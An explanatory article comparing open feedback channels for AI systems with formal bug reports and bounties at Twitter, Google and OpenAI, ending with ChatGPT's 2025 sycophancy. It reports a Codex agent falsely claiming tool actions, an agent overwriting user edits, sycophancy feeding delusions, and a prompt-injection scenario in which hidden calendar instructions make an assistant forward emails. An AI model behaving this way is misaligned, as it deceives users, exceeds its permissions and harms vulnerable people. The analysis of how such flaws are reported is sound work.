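# Open feedback channels for AI systems and how they differ from formal bug reporting

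## What a bug report requires, and which AI failures do not fit

A feedback channel for an AI system is any route by which a report of harm or unexpected behaviour can reach someone able to act on it, even if nobody built the route for that purpose. Examples include the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply, a support ticket, and an angry public post that an engineer happens to read. Software developers have long relied on bug reports, which are stricter. A bug report is a structured account of a specific departure from specified behaviour, with steps to reproduce it. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a published scope. AI developers adopted both, but much of what people notice about AI products fits neither. For example, a user may report that a chatbot flatters her, or that a coding assistant seems to have got worse since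 last month. Such reports are called non-standard feedback because they describe harm or unexpected behaviour but fall outside the categories that a formal bug programme accepts.

*Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) traces the formal bug report from the logbooks of the 1940s to web-based trackers such as Bugzilla, public since 1998. In between, users phoned customer support and received the repaired program on a floppy disk. Bugzilla gave reports structured fields and a status that changes as work progresses. Each field holds information a developer needs to act on the report, and people who report AI failures often cannot supply it.

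### From submission to closure

Mozilla's *Bug Writing Guidelines* for reporting faults in the Firefox browser include a short example. A user opens Gmail and, instead of her inbox, sees a message that her browser does not support cookies. She summarizes the problem in about ten words and lists what she did, starting with the click that launched Firefox. She then gives the expected result (the inbox displays correctly) and the actual result (the cookie message, error -91). She also picks the component she thinks is at fault. Mozilla's wiki describes choosing the right category as the first step towards getting a bug to the responsible engineer.

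*Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) ranks steps to reproduce as the part of a bug report that developers find most helpful, followed by stack traces (the program's record of where it failed), test cases, observed behaviour, screenshots and expected behaviour. Expected behaviour presumably comes last because the developers of a browser already know what it should do. Mozilla tells users that there is probably no use in reporting a problem they cannot reproduce, unless they have unique information about it.

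Next, someone else tries to reproduce the fault. In the workflow that Torun and colleagues describe, customer support does this, asking the user for more details until the fault appears reliably. In the *Bug Life Cycle* of WebKit, an open-source browser engine, a new report stays "unconfirmed" until a person with the right privileges has looked at it. That person may mark it as a duplicate, as "invalid" if it does not describe a problem with WebKit, or as "worksforme" if the fault seems absent from the latest code. The label "wontfix" is for the rare valid bug that the project has a specific reason not to fix.

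A confirmed bug then needs a severity and an owner. Sorting reports by validity, urgency and owner is called triage. The Netscape browser team used five levels of severity, from critical to trivial. Torun and colleagues note that even with such scales, team members interpret the same symptoms differently. If the project manager or team lead decides that the bug deserves a fix, a developer finds the faulty code and writes a patch, and a colleague reviews it. At WebKit, the person who reported the bug typically runs the new version to check whether the problem still occurs. If it does, the bug is reopened; otherwise, it is closed once a public release contains the fix.

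This procedure works because a browser usually has a specification, written or at least shared, so "expected result" means something other than what the reporter would have liked. A reviewer on Mozilla's bug tracker once complained of people who file "Firefox should do what I want" when they should file "Firefox doesn't do X correctly". It also works because a browser's faults usually recur when someone repeats the steps, and because each part usually has a maintainer who can change it without changing the rest. The procedure also depends on one well-described occurrence being enough to show the fault.

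Bugs in ordinary software are not always reproducible. Programmers use the word "Heisenbug" for a fault that changes or disappears when someone tries to observe it, and Torun and colleagues cite a study of four large open-source projects in which between 12.77% and 24.26% of reported bugs were not reproducible. So the difference in reproducibility between AI systems and ordinary software is partly one of degree.

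### Where AI failures leave the path

Public issue trackers for AI agents give some idea of how often failures fit poorly into a bug report. An agent is a language model (the text-generating program behind a chatbot) together with a "harness", ordinary code that gives the model its task, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 32,373 issues from the public trackers of four such projects: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered these down to 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse and sorted them by hand. In 255 of them (8.4%), the failure appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the harness handled that response badly. These failures are harder to fit into a bug report, but most of the reports concerned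 more ordinary failures, such as network trouble.

The largest group among them, 108 reports, consists of silent errors, in which the agent produces something fluent but wrong without warning. In one Codex report, the agent said it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never granted it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of such calls. To notice the failure, a user had to compare the agent's account with the log. Crashes were rarer (71 reports) but much easier to see, and the most discussed issue in the sample was a crash.

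Repair went poorly too. Chen and colleagues sorted the 255 reports by what the developers did with them:

| Developers' response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Merged a change to the harness | 62 |
| Attributed the failure to the model | 39 |
| Took part in the discussion without settling where a fix belonged | 116 |
| Took no part | 38 |

One user complained that Codex overwrote his changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In a browser, an answer like that would identify the component at fault and who is responsible for it, but a model has no module for respecting other people's edits. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and further training to correct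 one habit can change others. The sample leans towards reports that had already attracted attention, from people able to use a developer's tracker, so it probably makes the general picture look better than it is.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why a correct observation may still not amount to a bug. Everybody expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so the vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one missed email, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter would matter much more. Cattell and colleagues place AI failures along a range, from events that a developer cannot accept even once to failures that become an issue only when a very large number of data points, each tolerable alone, add up. A bug tracker handles the first kind well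 but has no natural place for the second, because no single entry would describe a bug.

Nobody needs to argue about whether the inbox appeared in the Gmail example, but a flaw is harder to establish when a system makes judgements. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation models, which apply a long rulebook on hate speech, spam and harassment to billions of people. An outsider can assemble a set of decisions that looks damning without showing a flaw in the system. The company can also reject a valid report by asserting that the system is within its normal error rates, and the outsider cannot check.

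AI failures also do not fit the way bug reports are closed. Most companies offer their consumer models as online services and do not make the version apparent to the user. After a fix, the reporter cannot run the old and new versions side by side, as a WebKit volunteer can. If the bad behaviour stops, she does not know whether the developer fixed it or it just happened not to recur.

### How many attempts it takes to see a rare fault

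Luck here has a size. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain question in 1 of every 200 replies, and that each reply is independent of the others. One attempt comes out clean with probability 199/200, or 0.995. The probability of seeing the fault at least once in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 20 attempts this gives 1 − 0.905, or about 9.5%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault needs 0.995ⁿ to fall to 0.05, so

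n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

or about 600 attempts. A conscientious tester who tries the question 20 times will therefore conclude "works for me" roughly nine times out of ten, and the report will have been true all along. Meanwhile a service that answers the question 100,000 times a day gives the harmful answer about 500 times a day.

The same arithmetic applies after a fix. Twenty clean replies in a row are weak evidence that anything has changed, since even a system with a 14% fault rate would produce them about one time in twenty.

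Including the failure rate in the report partly solves this problem. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that anyone who reports a bad output also state how often it appears for relevant prompts. A developer can test a claim such as "ten harmful answers in 2,000 runs", so many probabilistic faults can be reported formally. But measuring a rate is a lot to ask of someone who saw the answer once, on a phone. The rate is also useful only if the tester has recreated the right conditions. Chen and colleagues found that failures could depend on a long preceding context, the state of the user's files and a particular sequence of model behaviours. If the test leaves out whatever triggered the failure, the measured rate may be zero whether the tester makes 20 attempts or 600.

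### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

Whether a recipient considers a report can depend on which of four terms they apply to it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines all four. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A *hazard*, the term safety engineers use, is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. *Vulnerability*, the term security professionals use, has the same definition as *hazard*.

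In practice, "vulnerability" usually implies an attacker. The operators of CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, define it as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, as quoted by Cattell and colleagues. A flaw that can cause harm without an attacker, such as a worn stair, is a hazard. The narrower, security sense of "vulnerability" is the useful one for AI systems. The distinction matters for reporters because, as Longpre and Appel point out, developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws.

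Cattell and colleagues define "flaw" differently, as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, so what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has defined. The FLARE-AI definition includes breaches of an *implicit* policy, so a developer cannot shrink the category by leaving a rule unwritten. However, people will disagree about what the implicit policy is.

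The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which explains the definitions the organisation proposes to regulators, has the most helpful wording for harm that builds up slowly. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to a person's health. Under this definition, a series of events that leads to harm counts as an incident even if none of the events would count alone.

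### Two reports about one assistant

Two reports concern a hypothetical assistant that stores its users' documents and remembers earlier conversations. In the first, a user asked for her tax summary and the assistant showed her a stranger's. In the second, a woman writes that her brother believes his neighbours are spying on him, that he talks to the assistant every night, and that it keeps telling him his suspicions make sense. The second report describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to put flattery or agreement ahead of truth or the user's interest.

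The first report goes through triage quickly. Nobody disputes the expected result, that users see only their own files, and the reporter has a screenshot and a time. A developer first checks whether the stranger's file exists, since a model can also invent a plausible tax summary. If it exists, the access records should show how it reached the wrong account, so the team doesn't need to reproduce the error. Severity is high, the security team owns the problem, and the fix is likely to be a change to a permission check or to how the service stores temporary copies. The team can write a test that fails before the change and passes after it. The event is an incident, and the weakness behind it is a vulnerability if someone could use it to obtain files on purpose.

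The sister has trouble with the first field of the bug report. She is not the user, and she may have no account or transcript. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the person reached it and the location, but she may know only the name of the app. Her expected result is that the assistant should have disagreed with her brother, or at least stopped agreeing. It is hard to say at which message, because many of the replies might seem tactful when read on their own. If a tester pastes one of the brother's questions into a new conversation, the months of earlier conversation are missing, so the tester may well get a sensible answer and mark the report "worksforme". Another tester may reproduce the reply and see nothing wrong with it.

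A developer who takes the report seriously still cannot judge its severity, because that depends on the brother's condition, which the developer cannot observe. The report also has no clear component owner. The cause might be the stored memories, the company's standing instructions to the model, or a habit from training. If it is training, the fix will change how the assistant talks to everyone. To check whether the fix worked, the developer has to measure the assistant's agreement with false beliefs across many long conversations, and someone must first design a way to score it.

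Yet the sister's report is no less serious. If the brother has come to harm and the conversations contributed to it, they meet the OECD's definition of an incident. If he has not, the situation is a hazard. Either way, the assistant's behaviour is a flaw under the FLARE-AI definition, provided one accepts that an assistant has an implicit duty not to feed a delusion. But it is hard to call the behaviour a vulnerability, since nobody is attacking the system, so a programme that accepts only vulnerabilities will reject the report.

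A developer could bring part of the sister's complaint into the formal system by writing down how the assistant should respond to a user's false beliefs and testing for it. Later reports could then cite that specification. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) observes that such flaws often surface only once millions of people are using a model. Shayne Longpre, the lead researcher behind several of these proposals, told Stanford HAI that people either email a flaw to the developer and never see it again or broadcast it on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. An open feedback channel would accept the sister's report but not promise her an answer. The table compares typical arrangements, though individual programmes vary.

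| | Formal bug reporting | Open feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A user, tester or security researcher who can describe the fault technically | Anyone affected, including people who do not use the system |
| Scope | Departures from specified behaviour; in a bounty, often security flaws only | Any harm or unexpected behaviour, including matters of taste and judgement |
| Evidence | Steps to reproduce, expected and actual results, version, logs | A vote, a story, a screenshot or a partial transcript |
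| Reward | Usually none for an ordinary bug; money for a valid report within a bounty's scope | Usually none |
| Unit of analysis | One fault, which one good report can establish | Often a pattern across many conversations or many reports |
| Remedy | A patch to an identifiable part, with a test | Retraining, new instructions to the model, a change to the product or its purpose, or a return to an earlier version |
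| Reply to the reporter | Requests for detail, a visible status, often an invitation to check the fix | Often an automatic acknowledgement or silence |

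## Bounty programmes at Twitter, Google and OpenAI: what they accept and what they send elsewhere

Bounty rules are a good guide to which AI failures a developer will treat as bugs, because the company has to specify which reports it will pay for. In 2021 Twitter experimented with paying outsiders to find social bias in one of its models. Google and OpenAI have since opened ongoing programmes for AI problems, with narrower scopes, and both send most complaints about what a model writes to unpaid channels.

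### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's automatic image cropping favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), the thread spread over a weekend, and users began to post their own test pictures of people of different races, genders and ages. Madland's complaint would have been hard to file in a bug tracker. When two people stand too far apart to fit in a preview, every crop leaves someone out, so no single picture has an obviously correct "expected result".

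Twitter's cropping software used a model that Twitter had trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model gave each point on a grid a "saliency" score, a prediction of how strongly that point attracts attention. The cropping code then cut the picture so that the highest-scoring point stayed in view.

Some users saw that individual pictures could not establish a pattern, and one of them ran 92 trials with photographs from a research collection of faces. On plain white backgrounds, the software tended to favour Black faces, the opposite of what the individual pictures had suggested. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) thought the experiment too small to settle the matter.

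Yee and her co-authors worked at Twitter and could run the model as often as they liked. They collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities with public labels for gender and ethnicity, and kept four groups that were large enough to compare: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they placed a random photograph from each side by side and recorded which one contained the most salient point, repeating this 10,000 times. An unbiased model would select each group about half the time, give or take one percentage point. Twitter's model selected white women over Black men in 63.5% of the draws. Across all pairs, it strongly favoured women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people.

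The standard they applied, demographic parity, compares the rates at which the model picks each group. For Black men against white women the ratio is

0.365 / 0.635 ≈ 0.57

where parity would give 1. The standard counts a ratio as disparate impact when it falls below 1 by more than a chosen tolerance.

Yee and colleagues also suggest why honest users could get opposite results. When they scored each photograph alone instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more, whereas the 92-trial experiment used white backgrounds. They call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity. They are more confident about another mechanism. Two faces in a group photograph often have nearly equal scores, but the code always picks the higher one, so everyone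 who posts the picture gets the same crop and the face that scored slightly lower is always left out.

Users had also complained that the software cropped photographs to women's bodies. The evidence for this was weaker. In samples of 100 photographs per gender, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the model had selected a jersey number or a badge. Yee and colleagues still did not consider the complaint closed. They argued that no fairness measure could settle whether software should choose the crop at all, and recommended that Twitter abandon saliency-based cropping and give users more control. In May 2021, about eight months after Madland's tweet, Twitter began to show ordinary photographs uncropped in its mobile timeline.

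### Scoring harms by a rubric

Twitter then opened the same model to outsiders in a contest that began on 30 July 2021. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the company's machine learning ethics team, and Jutta Williams, a product lead on that team, ran the contest. Tech Brew (2021) reports that Twitter billed it as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias and gave out $7,000 in prizes. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, entrants received the model and the cropping code and had to build their own assessment with both numbers and qualitative argument. Twitter posted the scoring rubric in advance on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties.

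Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the rubric as the hardest part. It had to be concrete enough for judges to compare entries and broad enough to admit harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of. The organisers varied the points by type of harm. They emphasised representational harm, in which a depiction reinforces a group's subordinate position, because they thought researchers had neglected it. Judges graded both the entrant's code and her explanation of why her approach and perspective mattered. An entrant could therefore win without showing that the system departed from its specification or proposing a patch.

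| Prize | What the entry showed |
|---|---|
| First | The model favours slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
| Second | The model rarely picks people with white hair in group pictures; the entry also examined group photographs that included people with disabilities |
| Third | In memes, the model favours English text over Arabic script |
| Most innovative | The model prefers emojis with lighter skin |
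| Most generalisable | Simple padding around a picture prevents the crop |

These findings were new to Twitter, whose own study had covered only race and gender. By then, though, the company had already begun to remove the crop, and Madland and the other users had found the original problem without pay. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that $7,000 among five winners averages $1,400 each, with nothing for anyone else. It also called the cropping algorithm relatively unimportant. Users could already test it by posting pictures from a dummy account, which they could not do with the software that ranks the timeline or matches users to advertisements.

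Twitter also had an easier task than a company with a standing bounty. In a contest, entries compete for a fixed sum and judges rank them at the end. Several entrants reported similar harms, and Twitter could treat this as confirmation. A programme that pays for each valid report would have to decide whether those entries described the same flaw and who had found it first.

### What Google pays for

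Google ran into that problem soon after October 2023, when it began paying for bugs in its generative AI products. Google (2023) initially excluded issues it already knew about and harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports more than 140 submissions in the first year and over $50,000 in rewards. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same proportion as in Google's other bounties.

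The programme excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its rules forbid. Google explained that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so its harm to users is hard to judge. Google's bounties also go to whoever reports a problem first, and Google had no good rule for deciding whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Finally, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case paying for each would never exhaust them.

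Staff sometimes could not reproduce the fault in a report that was within scope, even when the report was well written and included a clear screen recording. They could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the reporter was wrong, or the fault occurred only about once in every hundred attempts.

In October 2025, Google opened a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program with a single set of rules. The programme absorbed the AI issues from an older Google bounty for product abuse. Researchers had told Google that they wanted a wider scope that included jailbreaks, but the new programme still excludes them. By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025).

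According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays for attacks that modify a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters (the numbers that make it work). It also pays for attacks that plant a lasting manipulation in someone else's AI environment, enable server features without authorisation, or persistently disable a service. An attack that modifies a victim's account earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a second tier that includes Google's AI Studio. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in both tiers. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

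In all of these cases the attacker acts against another user or Google itself, unlike a person who gets a chatbot to write something vile that only she sees. Google still asks researchers to report jailbreaks and "alignment issues" (cases where a model behaves contrary to its developer's intentions), but through the feedback function inside the product.

Google told researchers that the bounty exists to attract reports of security and abuse problems and to promptly reward the people who send them. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, content problems call for long-term safety training across the whole model, and the in-product route records the model version and user's context, which the safety teams need for diagnosis. Because this training responds to trends across many reports, Google cannot promptly pay someone for contributing to a trend it has not yet detected.

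The point about context is a good one, because Google's staff had often failed to reproduce what they saw in a recording. But it only supports sending reports from inside the product, and Google could in principle reward reports sent that way. The argument about prompt payment is stronger because it would hold even if every report came with perfect records.

Google also does not require a problem to have a complete fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, written for the older bounty, describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". A company may want to keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse, and Google was willing to pay for reports of these risks.

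### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's rules put much more weight on whether a problem can be fixed. The company has run a security bounty since April 2023. An earlier version of its terms had a section on model issues headed "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT.", which explained that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly and often need substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) through a separate model-behaviour form, and offered no reward for them.

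On 25 March 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk but do not count as security vulnerabilities. Most of its scope concerns agents (OpenAI, 2026). The leading example is third-party prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. Researchers can also report agents that take disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. The programme also accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and of ways around account suspensions and anti-automation controls.

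Jailbreaks are out of scope. For anything not on the list, OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay, and requires both "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps".

OpenAI's safety and security teams sort submissions together and may pass a report from one programme to the other, so a researcher who chooses the wrong programme need not lose her report. OpenAI wants the security programme to receive reports of an assistant giving a user data beyond her permissions, such as a stranger's tax summary. A transfer can change how much a report earns. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives the maximum as $7,500 for safety and $100,000 for security. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the full $7,500 requires a severe, consistently reproducible issue and a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations,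 and OpenAI keeps discretion over all amounts.

For prompt injection, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement gives no number of runs, and the number matters. Suppose that a reviewer tries an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack that truly succeeds half the time passes this check with probability

P(X ≥ 5) = 638 / 1024 ≈ 62%

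so OpenAI would turn away a report that meets its own standard more than a third of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 5% would pass only about 6 times in 100,000.

That 5% attack could still be serious. If an attacker hides instructions on a page that 10,000 agents visit, about 500 of them will follow the instructions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high for similar reasons. It also quotes a more lenient passage from the programme's detailed rules, which says OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is still high impact and the researcher shows that it was not a fluke. A researcher with a 5% attack should therefore report the number of successes and attempts. Twenty successes in 400 runs are much better evidence of a real weakness than three in five,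 although only three in five exceeds the 50% threshold.

### Paying for jailbreaks in private

OpenAI does sometimes pay for jailbreaks, in separate campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh conversation. Participants had to apply. Anthropic has run similar campaigns, and the Effective Altruism Forum post puts its current maximum reward at $35,000.

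The design deals with most of Google's difficulties. A fixed list of questions determines whether a jailbreak works and how serious it is. A prize for the first complete success removes the need to compare duplicates, and the application process limits the number of submissions. However, the company hears only about harms it has already written questions for, from people it has already chosen, so Madland's complaint could not have reached it this way.

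Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* favours bounties in which a third party sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pays people who expose behaviour beyond them. The developer would then no longer decide what counts as a valid report. It also warns that, as models become more capable, accidents and the spread of harmful knowledge may come to outweigh the benefits of such bounties.

### Three reports under both sets of rules

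Suppose a researcher sends a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions from one of her test accounts to another. In seven attempts out of ten, when she asks the assistant in the receiving account what is on her calendar today, it forwards her recent emails to the sender. Google would treat this as a leak of sensitive data, worth up to $15,000 in a flagship product. OpenAI would treat it as prompt injection with data theft, and she could earn up to $7,500 because the success rate meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. If the attack worked only once in ten attempts, she would have to rely on OpenAI's exception for high-impact probabilistic exploits. Google's announcement sets no minimum success rate, but its staff would need to see the attack work.

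Another researcher finds a role-play prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxic gas at home. The prompt works every time and the possible harm is grave, but neither public programme pays for the report. Google sends her to the product's feedback function. OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, so her best chance of a reward is a private campaign, if one is open, covers chemical harm and accepts her application.

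The remaining report is the sister's, about the assistant that keeps agreeing with her brother's suspicions of his neighbours. Google classes this as a content or alignment problem and directs such reports to the product's feedback function. But she has no access to her brother's account, and a report sent from her own would include the wrong conversation as context. At OpenAI she could try the case-by-case clause and fairly argue that the problem has a direct path to user harm. However, the clause also requires a discrete remedy, and a request that the assistant stop agreeing with him doesn't meet that requirement.

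Her report could qualify if someone else investigated it. For example, a researcher might discover that the assistant's memory feature has saved "the user's neighbours are spying on him" as a fact and inserts it into each new conversation. He might then propose that the feature store such claims as the user's beliefs. The harm is the same, but OpenAI might pay for this report because it includes a mechanism and a specific change. The clause in effect rewards diagnosis, which outsiders can seldom do without the conversation and some knowledge of how the product works.

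### The policies of 264 vendors

Google and OpenAI are unusual in having rules this detailed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists. For each company they searched bounty platforms, the standard file in which websites publish security contacts, and the open web. They found a policy or contact page for 168 companies, while the other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability.

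About 40% of the companies ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Of the 264 companies, 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. The share was highest among makers of AI models, at 48%. The researchers then coded what the 48 policies that mention AI risks accept and exclude. The table shows some of their counts and the acceptance rates calculated from them.

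| Type of issue | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond a user's authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies accept AI problems most readily when a security team would recognise the result from ordinary software. The ordering is clear, although the counts are small and the paper's summary gives a slightly different rate for hallucination (17%). Companies' most common reasons for excluding a problem were that the reporter had not shown enough impact (eight companies) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility, and only two, including OpenAI, argued that they could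 not patch the problem.

Eight companies, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, excluded AI issues from rewards but named another route, such as a form or a safety email address. None paid for reports sent that way. Piao and colleagues could not tell from the policies which department reads these reports, and list the question as future work.

A few companies have accepted reports of broader problems. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gave researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. Twitter had earlier invited people to test its cropping model for bias.

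Piao and colleagues checked whether the policies match the failures people experience, using 320 incidents involving these vendors from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on press reports and submissions. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of the vendors accept reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), which account for less than a tenth of the incidents.

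This mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. Journalists notice a chatbot's racist answer more easily than a data leak that a company quietly repairs, so the database overstates the share of content problems. A company may accept AI reports even if its policy does not mention AI. The makers of the coding tool Cursor, whose policy also left out AI, patched a prompt injection flaw. The policy data ends in August 2025, before Google's dedicated programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began. Those two programmes would add accepted reports of data leaks and agent misuse, but would hardly change the figures for content.

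### Is the narrow scope justified?

The argument that accepting jailbreaks would bring in too many reports is the hardest for outsiders to check. Google's total of 140 reports in a year seems small, but it excludes jailbreaks, which anyone with a chatbot and a free evening can produce. If Google paid for each one, it would probably receive far more reports. Some would take hundreds of attempts to confirm, leaving staff less time for reports of stolen email.

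The difficulty of paying fairly seems to me the best reason to send such reports elsewhere, at least for a programme that rewards the first reporter. If 4,000 people report that a chatbot has become too flattering, their reports are valuable because there are so many. The company could pay only the first person, who may just have been quicker to complain, or split the reward into 4,000 trivial sums. Twitter avoided this problem by running a contest, but a contest has a closing date, and people notice failures all year round.

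The argument from fixability is weaker. Twitter stopped using its saliency model for most photographs instead of repairing it, which helped users just as much. Google has paid for reports of abuse risks that it expected to contain rather than remove. Fixing a problem that needs months of retraining is expensive, but the company still benefits from hearing about it early. Fixability makes a programme easier to administer because it gives the company a quick way to decide when to close a report and pay the reporter, but it has no bearing on how much the report matters.

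So a company can reasonably refuse to pay for most reports about content. The objection is that it often gives the reporter nothing else. Among the policies that mention AI, 65% commit to a timeline for answering vulnerability reports, but people whose reports fall outside a policy's scope cannot count on that commitment. There is little direct evidence of how often they get a reply. Shayne Longpre's remark about emailed flaws is not a measurement, and Google's and OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how many content reports their teams read, answer or act on.

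Lack of pay and lack of reply also affect different people. A security researcher who might spend three weeks on jailbreaks will probably choose other work if nobody pays. The sister wasn't looking for a flaw and would have written without pay. She needs to know that a person has read her message and whether anything will happen to her brother's assistant, and a company can tell her that without deciding what her report is worth. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that vendors track reports of content problems through dedicated channels, without asking that bounties cover them, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm.

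The same lack of data makes it hard to judge the paid programmes. A few days after OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty, Quinn found two rewarded reports with an average payment of $500. By the time the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, six reports had been rewarded and the recent average payment was $250, the programme's minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules to avoid paying. OpenAI could help outsiders choose between these explanations by publishing how many reports it rejected and why.

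## ChatGPT in 2025: votes, testers' doubts and letters from users

In the spring of 2025 ChatGPT became too eager to please, praising poor ideas and agreeing with false beliefs, sometimes dangerously. No bug bounty would have paid for a report of this, but OpenAI heard about it from strangers who emailed its chief executive, from its own testers and from people who wrote to customer support. The company withdrew its most flattering update within days, after users mocked it in public, but took months to deal with the same behaviour in long private conversations, where some users were losing touch with reality.

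### Emails in March, doubts in April

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They date one of the first signs of the problem to March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Altman passed the emails to some of his lieutenants and told them to look into the matter. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this "got it on our radar" as a new behaviour.

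The emails were not complaints, and someone sorting them by tone would probably have filed them as praise. They were useful because they were odd, several people sent similar ones, and they reached someone who could order an inquiry.

In the same month, a woman in Utah reported a similar problem to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Her position was much like that of the sister in the earlier example. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* published her complaint months later, after a public records request.

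Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

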